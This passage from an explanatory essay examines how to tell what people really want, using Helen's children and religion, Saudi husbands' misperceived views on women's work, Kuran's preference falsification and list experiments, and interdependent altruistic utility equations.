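Kate may also be saying what the people around her expect to hear. Even if she isn't, she may be reporting a belief rather than a preference. Suppose she admits that she never feels like going to church and says she wishes she did. She may have a second-order preference, or she might just believe that a good person would want to go to church, or that wishing to be more devout is good. She can believe either of these things without wishing she felt like going, just as someone can believe he ought to enjoy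 opera and be content not to.

To tell the two apart, Helen could look for signs that the wish affects Kate. Someone who wants to want to go might ask Ruth to call for her on Sunday, or try another church in case it was the vicar she disliked. She might at least be sorry when another year goes by. If Kate does nothing and doesn't mind, she probably only believes she ought to want to go. But Helen is then checking Kate's claim against her behaviour and feelings, so the claim wasn't enough by itself.

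Knowing whether Kate would be better off wanting to go to church would show only whether Helen's wish is sensible. The same is true of a smoker who says he would prefer not to want cigarettes. It seems natural to ask whether smoking is bad for him, but he could agree that it is and still not wish to lose the desire. The question is also much harder to answer about religion, because what counts as being better off depends on one's values. Helen and a convinced atheist would disagree about whether a religious life was good for Kate.

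### What Peter feels

Unlike Simon and Kate, Peter feels a longing to go in. It comes over him unprompted, and he would rather it didn't, so he can't be putting it on to please his mother. It also affects what he notices. He hears the bells when his wife doesn't, and he knows what time evensong starts. If Helen's own faith began with a feeling like this, she may well think that Peter is closer to faith than Simon is.

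But it isn't clear what Peter longs for. He might miss the singing, or being eight years old, or his father, who used to take him. Even if he longs to feel close to God, he may not want the life that goes with it. A person who thinks roller coasters are safe can ride them for the feeling of danger without wanting to be in danger. Similarly, Peter could want an hour of candlelight and psalms without wanting to pray every morning, give up a tenth of his income and serve on a church committee.

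The feelings test also misses preferences that nobody feels. A man who wills his house to his sister rather than to the state may feel nothing when he signs the will and never think about it again, but he still prefers that she get the house. David Hume thought some desires were so calm that people knew them mainly by their effects. Freese (2008), in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, notes that someone can think chocolate ice cream tastes better and still prefer vanilla because she believes it is healthier.

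Religious people have particular reason to reject the feelings test. Christian writers on prayer describe long periods of "dryness", in which a believer feels nothing, and many regard carrying on through them as a sign of devotion. If Simon is going through such a period, his coldness during the services doesn't show that he doesn't want a religious life, and attending despite it might even show how much he wants one.

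Philosophers have also imagined creatures like the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who feel neither pleasure nor pain but still judge some things better than others and act on those judgments. If such creatures are possible, they have preferences without feelings. Helen could accept this and still doubt that satisfying a preference benefits someone who feels nothing about it. She may want her children to enjoy their faith because she wants them to be happy, but that wish is different from wanting them to have the faith.

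### Making sense of the whole person

On a coherence view, none of these signs decides the matter alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that saying what people want and believe means taking an "intentional stance" towards them, or treating them as rational agents in order to predict and make sense of what they do. The sociologist Freese draws on this idea and describes a preference as a simplification of everything going on inside a person. It belongs to the person as a whole, so nobody should expect to find it in one feeling or one part of the brain.

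According to Freese, saying that someone prefers vanilla to chocolate means that she will choose vanilla unless there is some reason why she doesn't, such as the vanilla having half melted. So Kate wants a religious life if something other than her preferences explains why she stays away from church, such as working on Saturday nights or being unable to face the vicar after her divorce. Peter wants a religious life if something other than his preferences explains his atheism, such as the prospect of his wife laughing at him.

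But the explanation can also be reversed. Perhaps Kate would rather have a secular life, and talks as she does for some other reason. She might have kept her friends from the choir and not want to lose them. Helen would do best to compare what the two explanations predict. The one about Kate's job looks right if she moves to day shifts and turns up in church the next week, but not if she takes up running on Sundays instead.

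In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), the philosopher Francesco Guala takes a position between behaviourism and mentalism. He argues that a preference is a disposition that depends on the person's beliefs, and that the same disposition can have different causes in different cases. Hausman accepts one consequence of this, that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, but he still thinks that a person's preferences are mental.

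Following Guala, we can ask which beliefs Simon's churchgoing depends on. Suppose he became convinced that there was no God. If he goes to church out of habit, or to stay on good terms with his family, he would probably keep going. Helen's son would then want to go to church on Sundays, which isn't the same as wanting a religious life. If he would stop going, or would go on but feel that it had lost its point, his churchgoing depends on his belief in God, and Helen has more reason to be pleased than his coldness suggested.

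This will not fully satisfy Helen. Different causes can produce the same disposition, so Simon and Ruth could be disposed to do exactly the same things, whatever they came to believe, even if only Ruth did them with joy. On Guala's account they would have the same preference, but Helen might reasonably say that only Ruth had given her what she wanted.

### People who only partly make sense

All of this works best with people who are reasonably consistent. Freese thinks it is an open question in each case whether a person acts like a unified agent. He isn't much troubled when people don't, because social scientists can then describe them without referring to preferences. Helen is in a worse position, because the person is her daughter and her wish is about her daughter's preferences.

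Suppose Kate would rather pray at home than go to church, because she dislikes the sermons. She would rather go for a run than pray at home, because the house is noisy. But she would rather go to church than go for a run, because running on a Sunday makes her feel guilty. Each preference makes sense on its own, but together they form a circle, so church has no rank among the three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, but A isn't longer than C, it is hard to say what "longer" means. On his view, Kate's circle casts doubt on whether she prefers any of these things to the others.

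Ruling out circular preferences may be too strict, since people who have them still seem to prefer things. If Kate is putting on her running shoes but accepts a lift to church instead, it would be strange to deny that she prefers church to a run. But it would also be strange to conclude that she wants a religious life, since she would skip church for an hour's quiet at home.

Suppose Ruth wants to go on believing in God for the rest of her life. She avoids certain books by atheists, although she is sure that God would protect her from doubt if she read them. So she has a belief about God, a wish to keep that belief and a prediction that she will keep it. The prediction doesn't fit well with avoiding the books, since someone who was sure of protection would have no reason to fear them. If Helen asks, Ruth says that she doesn't want to doubt God but does want to know the truth. She can honestly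 say both because she assumes that what she already believes is true.

It is hard to tell whether avoiding the books is part of what Ruth wants or part of how she gets it, so any method that infers her preferences by separating the two will have trouble. Her case also shows that coherence isn't always a good sign, since her actions, words and feelings about God agree partly because she avoids anything that might make them disagree. Helen may not mind if she only wants Ruth to want a religious life. If she also wants that desire to be informed, she might prefer a daughter who had read the books, had a bad year and was a little less consistent afterwards.

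### Which is the real Peter?

When the signs conflict, people often say that one of them shows what a person wants "deep down". Helen might say that the real Peter is the one who longs to go in. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that judgments like this depend heavily on what the person making them thinks is good.

Knobe starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it. Knobe then reverses the case, so that Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could get over it and join her friends, who all use the drug. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but people tend to think that the aversion is part of her true self. Knobe thinks people count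 a feeling as part of her true self if it draws her towards the good, whether or not she approves of it.

Isolating the effect of rejecting a desire requires a case in which neither desire seems better than the other. Knobe describes a student who loves one subject and reads about it late into the night, but always concludes on reflection that this is a mistake and that she ought to be studying another. According to Knobe, most people think the desire she rejects is closer to her true self. If reflection determined which desire was closer, one would expect the opposite. He speculates that philosophers may have been misled because the urges people reject in everyday life are so often bad.

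In earlier work, Knobe and the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom found that observers' own values affected which of a person's desires they took to be really that person's. If the same is true of Helen, she will think that Peter's longing is real and his atheism is a pose. His wife, if she thinks religion is harmful, will say that the real Peter is the one who keeps walking. Helen and his wife could agree about everything he does, says and feels, and still disagree about what he really wants.

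The same tendency could mislead Helen about all her children. She might decide that Simon's attendance shows what he really wants, whatever he says about the services. She might trust Kate's words over her attendance, and Peter's longing over both his words and his attendance. She would then believe that all four of her children really wanted a religious life, but only because she had used a different test for each doubtful case.

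If Knobe's student is a good guide, even people who didn't care about religion would tend to side with Peter's longing over his considered opinion. That wouldn't prove Helen right about him, because the studies are about how people decide which desire belongs to someone's true self. They don't show that people have true selves, or that observers are good at finding them. A defender of Frankfurt can also still say that what a person endorses on reflection matters to her freedom, whatever observers feel about her true self. But the defender can no longer rely on the heroin case alone, because the badness of heroin could be producing the intuition.

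### Whether Helen gets her wish

Helen may not know enough about her children. Dietrich and List stress that someone's evidence can fit several explanations when only one is true, and the remedy is to look for more. Helen could find out whether Kate works on Saturday nights, or ask Peter what he thinks about when he hears the singing.

But even complete knowledge might not be enough, for the same reason as with Tomas and Ines. If it is indeterminate whether Kate wants a religious life, it is also indeterminate whether Helen has got her wish.

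This leaves more of her wish intact than one might expect. Philosophers sometimes deal with a vague word by considering every reasonable way of making it precise. A man with no hair is bald on all of these readings and a man with a full head of hair is bald on none, even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. If one treats "wants" the same way, Ruth wants a religious life on every reasonable reading, so Helen's wish for her has definitely come true. If Helen had a fifth child who never went to church, said she would hate to, and felt slightly sick at the smell of incense, her wish for that child would definitely have failed. The outcome is unclear only for the children in between, and even they can come closer to fulfilling the wish. If Kate started going to church and nothing else about her changed, she would still want a religious life on every reading on which she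 did before, and probably on some others as well.

Peter may instead have no preference yet and could form one either way. Helen's asking might then lead him to form a preference when she thought she was only discovering one. Freese makes a similar point about researchers, whose ways of eliciting preferences help to construct them. If Helen asks Peter whether he misses church, he may form a different preference than if she asks whether he believes in the resurrection.

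Like Tomas, Helen can settle the matter by making her wish more definite. If she wants her children to feel what she feels at evensong, Peter may already do so, whatever he calls himself. If she wants someone who chooses to sit next to her on Sundays, Simon is enough. If she wants actions, words and feelings all together, only Ruth gives her that. Each version of the wish sets a different test, and whether a child passes is as clear as the facts about that child. But Helen has to decide which version she means before she sees how the children turn out. If she picks whichever test each child passes, she will always get her wish and learn nothing about them from it.

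However, Helen may instead want her children to really want a religious life, whatever really wanting turns out to be. Someone can want a gold ring in the same way, without knowing what makes a metal gold. A jeweller can tell the buyer whether the ring is gold because chemists have discovered what gold is, but nobody has made a comparable discovery about wanting. If there is nothing of that kind to discover, there would be no fact about whether Simon, Kate and Peter wanted what Helen hoped they would, even if she knew them perfectly.

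## Saudi husbands and women's work

Simon could tell his mother that church left him cold and risk only making her sad. Other people have more to lose by seeming to want the wrong thing. A man who expects his neighbours to look down on him if his wife takes a job may discourage her from working and say he disapproves of working wives, even if he doesn't. His behaviour and his words then agree, but both misrepresent what he wants.

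In 2017, fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women aged 15 and over had jobs. By custom, a husband usually made the final decision about whether his wife worked. Until 2011 the law required a male guardian's permission, and many firms kept asking for it after that. Judging by behaviour alone, most Saudi husbands seemed to want their wives at home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether they did.

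### What the men said and what they guessed

In October 2017, a survey company brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in 17 sessions of about 30. All had smartphones and at least some college education. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered questions on their phones, and every other chair was turned around so that nobody could see his neighbor's screen. The researchers never linked names to answers.

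Eighty-seven per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, and whoever guessed closest won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this "pluralistic ignorance", which they define as most people holding an opinion while wrongly believing that most others hold the opposite one. The hotel sample doesn't quite fit, because the median guess was 67 per cent. The typical man knew that most men were in favour and only underestimated how many. The definition better fits a 2020 national survey, in which 84 per cent of 703 married men were in favour. Men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives put support at 41 per cent on average, and those who discussed it very often put it at 80 per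 cent. Talking may correct the mistake, but men who expect disapproval may also avoid the subject.

### Correcting half of them

At the hotel, a random half of the men saw charts of how the men in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her details of jobs outside the home. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381.

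| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess at support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The husbands themselves reported all the later figures.

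Among men whose guesses had been too low or exactly right, the correction raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent. Among men who had guessed too high, sign-ups fell from 31 to 28 per cent, which could be chance. We would expect this pattern if fear of disapproval had been holding men back, but the difference between the two groups' responses wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also tested whether the information would affect women directly. In early 2020, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women who heard only that the company supported women's employment, 18 per cent chose the malls. Of those who also heard that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, 33 per cent did. In the end, 15 per cent of the first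 group and 27 per cent of the second turned up at the malls.

Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the husbands for their own opinions again, so the charts might have changed some men's views on women's work as well as their beliefs about their neighbours' views. Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, an experiment with 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Nearly everyone supported working mothers, but both men and women underestimated how many others did. Correcting these estimates left their own attitudes unchanged, but men became 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to nominate their wives for a career course instead of taking it themselves. These results cover only the first weeks after the correction, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

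The Saudi men who took the gift card weren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone can think that women should be *allowed* to work without wanting his own wife to, and some wives may not have wanted a job. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh and again found that people underestimated support for women working. But only 14 per cent of the male students and 23 per cent of the female students disagreed that family life suffers when a mother works full-time, and the students knew how common that view was. Correcting their mistake about women's work made them less favourable on one of the related questions and had no effect on the rest. So many of these students might have had mixed feelings about a working wife or mother even if they hadn't feared their neighbours' disapproval.

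### How silence keeps people silent

The economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains how a whole community could hide what it wants. Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference from his public preference, the one he expresses to others. One man's opinion rarely changes what a society does, so in deciding what to say he mostly weighs the harm honesty would do to his reputation against the discomfort of pretending. That harm depends on how many people seem to disagree with him, so each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

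Suppose Adel, Badr, Faisal, Hassan and Khalid work together and would all like their wives to have jobs. Each assumes that a colleague who hasn't said so disapproves. A man who speaks up loses 3 points of reputation for every other colleague who is still silent. He also loses something by keeping quiet, depending on how much he hates pretending. He speaks as soon as he would lose no more by speaking than by staying silent.

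| | Cost of keeping quiet | How many others must speak first | Does he speak? | If Badr's cost is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adel | 12 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Badr | 9 | 1 | yes | no |
| Faisal | 6 | 2 | yes | no |
| Hassan | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| Khalid | 0 | 4 | yes | no |

Adel speaks first, because he would lose 4 × 3 = 12 by speaking in front of four silent colleagues, which is no more than he loses by pretending. Badr then faces three silent colleagues and would lose 9, so he speaks too. Faisal would then lose only 6, and so on until even Khalid, who doesn't mind pretending at all, would lose nothing by speaking.

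Now suppose that pretending bothers Badr slightly less, so that he loses 8 by pretending instead of 9. After Adel speaks, Badr would still lose 9 by joining him, so he waits for a second person to speak. Faisal is also waiting for a second person, Hassan for a third and Khalid for a fourth, so Adel remains alone. All five men want what they wanted before, but someone counting the speakers would find one supporter instead of five.

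An observer also can't learn much from the average willingness to speak. If each of the five needed one other person to speak first, they would be more willing on average than the men in the table, but none of them would speak.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran uses the distinction between private and public preferences to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. By hiding their dislike of their governments, they had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow explosively.

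A trusted poll could have the same effect as Adel. If all five men learned that their colleagues approved, none would expect to lose anything by speaking. But this works only if they fear what their colleagues really think. Men who are hiding their own views may criticise Adel to keep up appearances, and knowing that they secretly agree won't help him much. The Saudi correction concerned only what men said anonymously, and it still increased sign-ups, so private opinion seems to matter to at least some people.

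If people hide a preference for long enough, it may also disappear. Living Economics, an educational website, gives the example of someone who may never think that women should have the same education as men because they have never heard the idea. Adel's grandson might sincerely want his wife at home because nobody in his family ever said anything else, and a poll would then find no hidden preference.

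### Neighbours who care what a man wants

Pressure of this kind often comes from people who have preferences about other people's preferences. Suppose Yusuf, an older neighbour, wants the men on his street to want a traditional family, so he is warm to men who praise tradition and cold to those who don't. If he only cared whether their wives stayed at home, he would have little reason to mind what anyone said over coffee.

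Of the 30 men on the street, 26 would be happy for their wives to work. Before Yusuf began encouraging the men to share his values, he could have learned this by listening to them. Because of how he encouraged them, all 30 now tell him that a wife belongs at home, and he can't identify the four who mean it.

Checking whether the men's words match their actions won't help Yusuf, because fear of him could produce both. Their feelings might be better evidence if he could observe them, but a man with something to hide will be careful not to look pleased when a neighbour's daughter becomes a doctor.

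The same thing can happen in a family even when nobody means to threaten anyone. Helen learns less from what Kate says about her faith if Kate knows what Helen hopes to hear, just as Amy does after she asks Bob to do the dishes. To find out what Kate thinks, Helen has to make it easy for Kate to disappoint her, and Kate has to believe that it will be easy.

Not all social pressure works this way. An employer who fires women when they marry may care only about what they do, and some of Yusuf's friends may praise tradition to stay on good terms with him. Pressure can also persist when few people apply it. In the Riyadh hotel, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, so much of the disapproval they expected from one another didn't exist.

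### Counting opinions without seeing them

Bursztyn and colleagues worried that some men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. They therefore used a method called a list experiment in a 2018 online survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men.

The researchers randomly gave half the men a list of three statements about the labour market, on subjects such as the minimum wage, and gave the other half the same list plus the statement about women working. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with. Because the split was random, both groups should agree with the same number of the first three statements on average. If the averages were 2.0 for the short list and 2.8 for the long one, the 0.8 difference would mean that 80 per cent agreed with the added statement. In the actual survey the estimate was also 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when the researchers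 asked men in the short-list group directly.

A man who reports "three" on the long list might support women working and two other things, or he might agree with everything except women working. Nobody can tell which, so he can answer honestly without revealing his view on women working. The answers "four" and "zero" do reveal it, because they mean he agrees with every statement or with none. Researchers therefore try to choose the other statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

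The method estimates what share of a group holds an opinion but can't identify who holds it, so a wife can't use it to find out what her husband thinks. Yusuf couldn't use it on his street either, because 15 men per list are far too few.

List experiments are imprecise even in large samples, because the answers to the other statements add noise. Suppose 730 men see each list and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.9. The estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for asking 730 men directly. The match between 80 and 82 per cent is therefore good evidence that men did not exaggerate hugely when asked directly, but they could still have exaggerated somewhat.

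The method also relies on people counting honestly, and on the added statement not changing their answers to the others. Even then, it can only show what people will admit when they feel safe, and a man who has talked himself into an opinion will include it in his count.

The 2018 survey also checked whether the men suspected one another of lying. Half guessed how other men had answered the question about women's work, and half guessed what other men truly thought. The two sets of guesses were almost the same, so the men didn't generally think that their neighbours privately approved of women working but were afraid to say so.

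### Do people underestimate each other everywhere?

In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of others in their country would agree, and the average guess was too low in every country.

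Few people risk being shunned for wanting to stop global warming, so preference falsification probably isn't the main cause. News coverage that gives sceptics a lot of space might contribute. Contact may matter too, as it seemed to in Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, an Irish survey, non-farmers underestimated how worried farmers were about the climate, but farmers didn't.

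Some of the error may come from a general tendency to guess too low when a proportion is large and too high when it is small, which people show even when they are estimating the number of dots on a screen. An unsure person who gives 35 per cent weight to the truth and 65 per cent to an even split would estimate Saudi support at 0.35 × 87 + 0.65 × 50 = 63 per cent, which is also the average guess in the hotel.

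*Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five surveys in Germany and the United States that support this explanation. In one of them, Kevin Tiede and his colleagues asked people whether they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do so. While 37 per cent said they would donate, only 4 per cent did. Participants slightly underestimated how many had said yes, guessing about 34 per cent, but greatly overestimated how many had donated, guessing 23 per cent.

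But uncertainty can't fully explain these errors if people start from an even split, because it would pull their guesses towards 50 per cent but never past it. The Gallup respondents guessed 43 per cent when the answer was 69, and Saudi men who rarely discussed women's work guessed 41 when it was 84. They must have started with a lower expectation, perhaps because they believed that most people are selfish or that Saudi society is very conservative. The Saudi men could have formed that belief over years of hearing nobody disagree with it.

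The surveys Milligan describes cast more doubt on the idea that correcting people's beliefs about others changes what they do. Telling participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate made them say they were more willing themselves, but had no clear effect on actual donations. Tiede cautions that saying one would donate and donating on the spot aren't directly comparable, and that people might give more if they had longer to decide and could choose the charity. Alkhuzam and colleagues also cite a review by Bursztyn and David Yang, which found that corrections usually affect behaviour less some time later than they do immediately.

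Kuran's theory doesn't imply that these corrections should have increased donations. If people hold back for fear of disapproval, correcting them should change what they do in view of others. Neighbours don't see a donation made in an online survey, but a wife's job at a shopping mall is much harder to hide. A Stanford researcher who wasn't involved in the surveys suggested something similar to Milligan, that visible behaviour such as protesting or vegetarianism might influence other people more than private donations.

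### A claim made to someone else

A sceptic could deny that the men revealed anything private in the hotel. What they said there was a claim made to researchers, at a time when the government was encouraging women to work, just as what they said at home was a claim made to their neighbours.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing about Kuran, recalls a man who told him that Sunstein would be great for a job and that he was "of course" voting against him. The compliment may have been sincere and the vote political, or the man may have praised Sunstein to please him. Sunstein also quotes a former Nazi who said it was hard to know who had opposed Hitler, because what a man said depended on where he was and whom he was with, and "you must still guess why he says what he says."

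Every answer has an audience, but some audiences have less power to reward or punish the speaker. The men's neighbours could gossip about them for years, while the researchers didn't know who had said what. An answer is better evidence when the speaker has little to gain by lying. Removing names doesn't always help, because an anonymous respondent may still want to think well of himself and has less reason to take the question seriously.

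Asking the same question before different audiences can also help show whether people are answering sincerely. Saudi men gave similar answers in a hotel, in an online survey and when a list format concealed their individual answers. In 2010–11, years before the experiment, 77 per cent of Saudi men told interviewers for the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. The men could have misled all of these audiences in the same direction, but that is harder to believe the more the audiences vary. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, survey researchers sometimes tell respondents that their answers will go to the government. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but also a reason to be careful, so if their answers change, it could be because they thought harder or because they were more guarded.

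The increase in sign-ups is weaker support for the men's private answers than it seems. A man who had no opinion about women's work and did whatever he thought his neighbours approved of would also sign his wife up after seeing the chart. The increase shows that men care what other men think, which is compatible with several views about what they want themselves.

Anyone who thinks a preference consists in what a person says has a bigger problem, because they have to specify which listener counts. If claims are only evidence of a preference, Badr's different answers may be easier to reconcile. Perhaps he would like his wife to work if the neighbours approved, but would otherwise rather she stayed at home. He could then tell the researchers that women should be allowed to work, discourage his own wife from looking for a job, and be honest with everyone. He would be falsifying his preferences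 only if he told Yusuf that he would want her at home whatever the neighbours thought.

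## Two people who each want the other to be satisfied

Whether Badr wants his wife to work might depend on whether his neighbours approve, and their approval might depend on whether men like Badr want it. When wants depend on each other like this, it isn't obvious that there is a fact about what anyone wants. The easiest case to work out is two friends who wish each other well, because two short equations describe it.

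Suppose Tomas and Ines have dinner together, and each cares how satisfied the other is with the evening. Then

U1 = u1 + aU2

U2 = u2 + bU1.

Here u1 is the satisfaction Tomas gets from the dinner itself, and U1 is his overall satisfaction, which also includes the pleasure he takes in Ines's satisfaction. The corresponding amounts for Ines are u2 and U2. The weight a is the number of points Tomas gains when Ines's overall satisfaction rises by one point, and b is the number she gains when his rises by one point. The weights are meaningful only if his points and hers are comparable.

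It is harder to say what u1 includes. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) describe a person's egocentric preferences as those they would use when deciding in isolation. But much of what Tomas likes about dinner with Ines is her company, which he can't have in isolation. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) better describes u1 as the utility of a thoughtless person who hasn't considered how the outcome affects anybody else. On this description, u1 can include Tomas's enjoyment of the company and any pleasure he takes in being generous, provided neither depends on how satisfied Ines is.

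### Solving the two equations

Putting the second equation into the first gives

U1 = u1 + a(u2 + bU1) = u1 + au2 + abU1,

and collecting the U1 terms gives

U1 = (u1 + au2)/(1 − ab).

By the same steps, U2 = (u2 + bu1)/(1 − ab). One can also keep substituting without ever collecting terms:

U1 = u1 + au2 + abu1 + a²bu2 + a²b²u1 + …

The first term is Tomas's own enjoyment, the second is his pleasure in Ines's enjoyment, and the third is his pleasure in her pleasure in his enjoyment. Grouping the terms in pairs gives (u1 + au2)(1 + ab + (ab)² + …). The second bracket is a geometric series, which adds up to 1/(1 − ab) as long as ab lies between −1 and 1, so both methods give the same answer.

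Suppose Tomas loves the food and Ines thinks it's all right, so u1 = 4 and u2 = 1. Let a and b both be 0.5. Then U1 = 4.5/0.75 = 6 and U2 = 3/0.75 = 4. These numbers fit the original equations, since 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

Jamison reaches the answer by a process in which each person starts with their own enjoyment, looks at how satisfied the other is, adjusts, looks again, and so on forever.

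| Round | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 5.875 | 3.8125 |
| Limit | 6 | 4 |

Jamison proves that the process converges for any two people whose weights both lie between −1 and 1, and that the limit satisfies the original equations. Negative weights represent people who enjoy each other's misfortune. If a and b were both −0.5, Tomas would end up at 4.67, higher than his own enjoyment of 4, because he would be glad that Ines was at −1.33.

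### When they care too much

If a and b are both 1, Tomas must be 4 points more satisfied than Ines, and Ines must be 1 point more satisfied than Tomas. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, and the formula divides by zero.

If a and b are both 2, the formula gives U1 = 6/(−3) = −2 and U2 = 9/(−3) = −3. These numbers satisfy both equations, but they have the wrong sign. Two people who enjoyed their dinner and adore each other come out miserable, and if the food were better, with u1 at 7, their satisfaction would fall to −3 and −5. Jamison's process instead takes Tomas from 4 to 6, 22 and 30, and on without limit. Jamison therefore defines satisfaction as the limit of the process and ignores solutions that the process never reaches. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) poses this kind of puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other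 and wear meters that show how happy they are.

For positive weights, the condition is that ab is less than 1. One weight can exceed 1 if the other is small enough, so Tomas can care more about Ines's satisfaction than his own if she cares little about his. In larger groups, checking each pair isn't enough. Suppose three friends each enjoy their evening by 1 point and give a weight of 0.5 to each of the other two. The product for any pair is only 0.25, but by symmetry all three would have the same satisfaction U, and U = 1 + 0.5U + 0.5U has no solution. With weights of 0.4, each friend's satisfaction would be 5. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) studies when systems of this kind give each person a unique ranking of outcomes. The well-behaved systems have a dominant diagonal, which roughly means that no one's concern for all the others together outweighs their concern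 for themselves.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) show in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that two friends who care about each other's satisfaction need not want the same things. As long as ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab doesn't affect how Tomas ranks two dinners, so he ranks them by u1 + au2, and Ines ranks them by u2 + bu1. These rankings always agree only if a = 1/b, which means ab = 1, and the equations break down at that point.

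A small change in how much each person cares about the other can also end their agreement. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, considers two people who each value their own money and the other's satisfaction from money. If they give the two equal weight, they rank every outcome alike. Tilley then raises the weight on the other person to 0.55 and lowers the weight on oneself to 0.45. Two friends with these weights can disagree if, for example, they find $40 and each can either accept an even split or insist that the other take everything. If both insist, they waste $2 arguing.

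| | Ines accepts a split | Ines insists |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas accepts a split | $20 each | Tomas $40, Ines $0 |
| Tomas insists | Tomas $0, Ines $40 | $19 each |

If Ines accepts a split, Tomas values insisting at 0.55 × 40 = 22 and splitting at 20. If she insists, he values insisting at 19 and giving in at 0.45 × 40 = 18. So he insists whatever she does, and she reasons the same way. They end up with $19 each, although both would prefer $20 each.

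Tilley's friends give each other more weight than themselves, but each still has a definite ranking, because each cares only about the other's satisfaction *from money*. If they cared as much about each other's overall satisfaction, a and b would both be 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and ab would be about 1.49, so the equations would have no sensible solution. Whether the equations have a sensible solution therefore depends on what the friends care about as well as how much they care.

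### Whatever you want

Suppose that on another evening neither friend has any preference about where to eat, except that the other should be satisfied. Then u1 and u2 are both 0 for every restaurant. With weights of 0.5, the only solution is U1 = U2 = 0, so both friends are indifferent between all the restaurants. If both weights are 1, the equations become U1 = U2 and U2 = U1, which hold for any number as long as it's the same for both. The friends could then consistently share any ranking of restaurants, but the equations don't determine which one. Simon and colleagues exclude this case because the equations contain no information about how much value anyone gets.

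A small preference is enough to end the deadlock in the equations. If Ines likes noodles very slightly more than pizza and Tomas has no preference of his own, both of them rank noodles higher. Real couples who keep asking each other what they want are in a somewhat different situation, because they usually have slight preferences but don't mention them, or each is trying to guess the other's. They need to talk, whereas talking wouldn't help a couple with no preferences at all, who would do better to toss a coin.

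### Her satisfaction or her vegetables

Economists call Tomas's concern so far non-paternalistic, because he goes by Ines's own view of how well she is doing. If he wants her to eat vegetables whether or not she likes them, his concern is paternalistic. One could write this as U1 = u1 + aw, where w is the value *he* puts on what she eats.

If Ines likes what Tomas thinks is good for her, both kinds of concern lead him to the same choice. If she prefers chips to spinach, a non-paternalistic Tomas orders chips for her, or gives her the money to order for herself. A paternalistic Tomas orders spinach and would dislike giving her money that she could spend on chips. The paternalistic Tomas also has no loop to solve, because w depends only on what is on her plate.

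Either kind of concern could lead Tomas to want Ines to *like* spinach, though neither is the same as wanting that. The paternalistic Tomas would like her to want spinach because she would then eat it when he isn't there. The non-paternalistic Tomas might encourage her to like it if the restaurant has run out of everything else, since she would be more satisfied with what she got.

There are also two kinds of non-paternalistic concern. Tomas could care about u2, Ines's own enjoyment, or about U2, her overall satisfaction. Simon and colleagues prefer U2 because it includes everything that matters to her, including other people. When the two friends choose a restaurant, Tomas ranks the options by u1 + au2 in either case, and b doesn't affect his ranking. The distinction does matter in at least three other situations.

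Whether Tomas cares about Ines's overall satisfaction or only about her own enjoyment matters, for example, when Ines cares about somebody else. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.6 to the satisfaction of her sister, whom Tomas has never met. If he gives a weight of 0.5 to Ines's overall satisfaction, he gives the sister a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If he cares only about Ines's own enjoyment, he gives the sister no weight.

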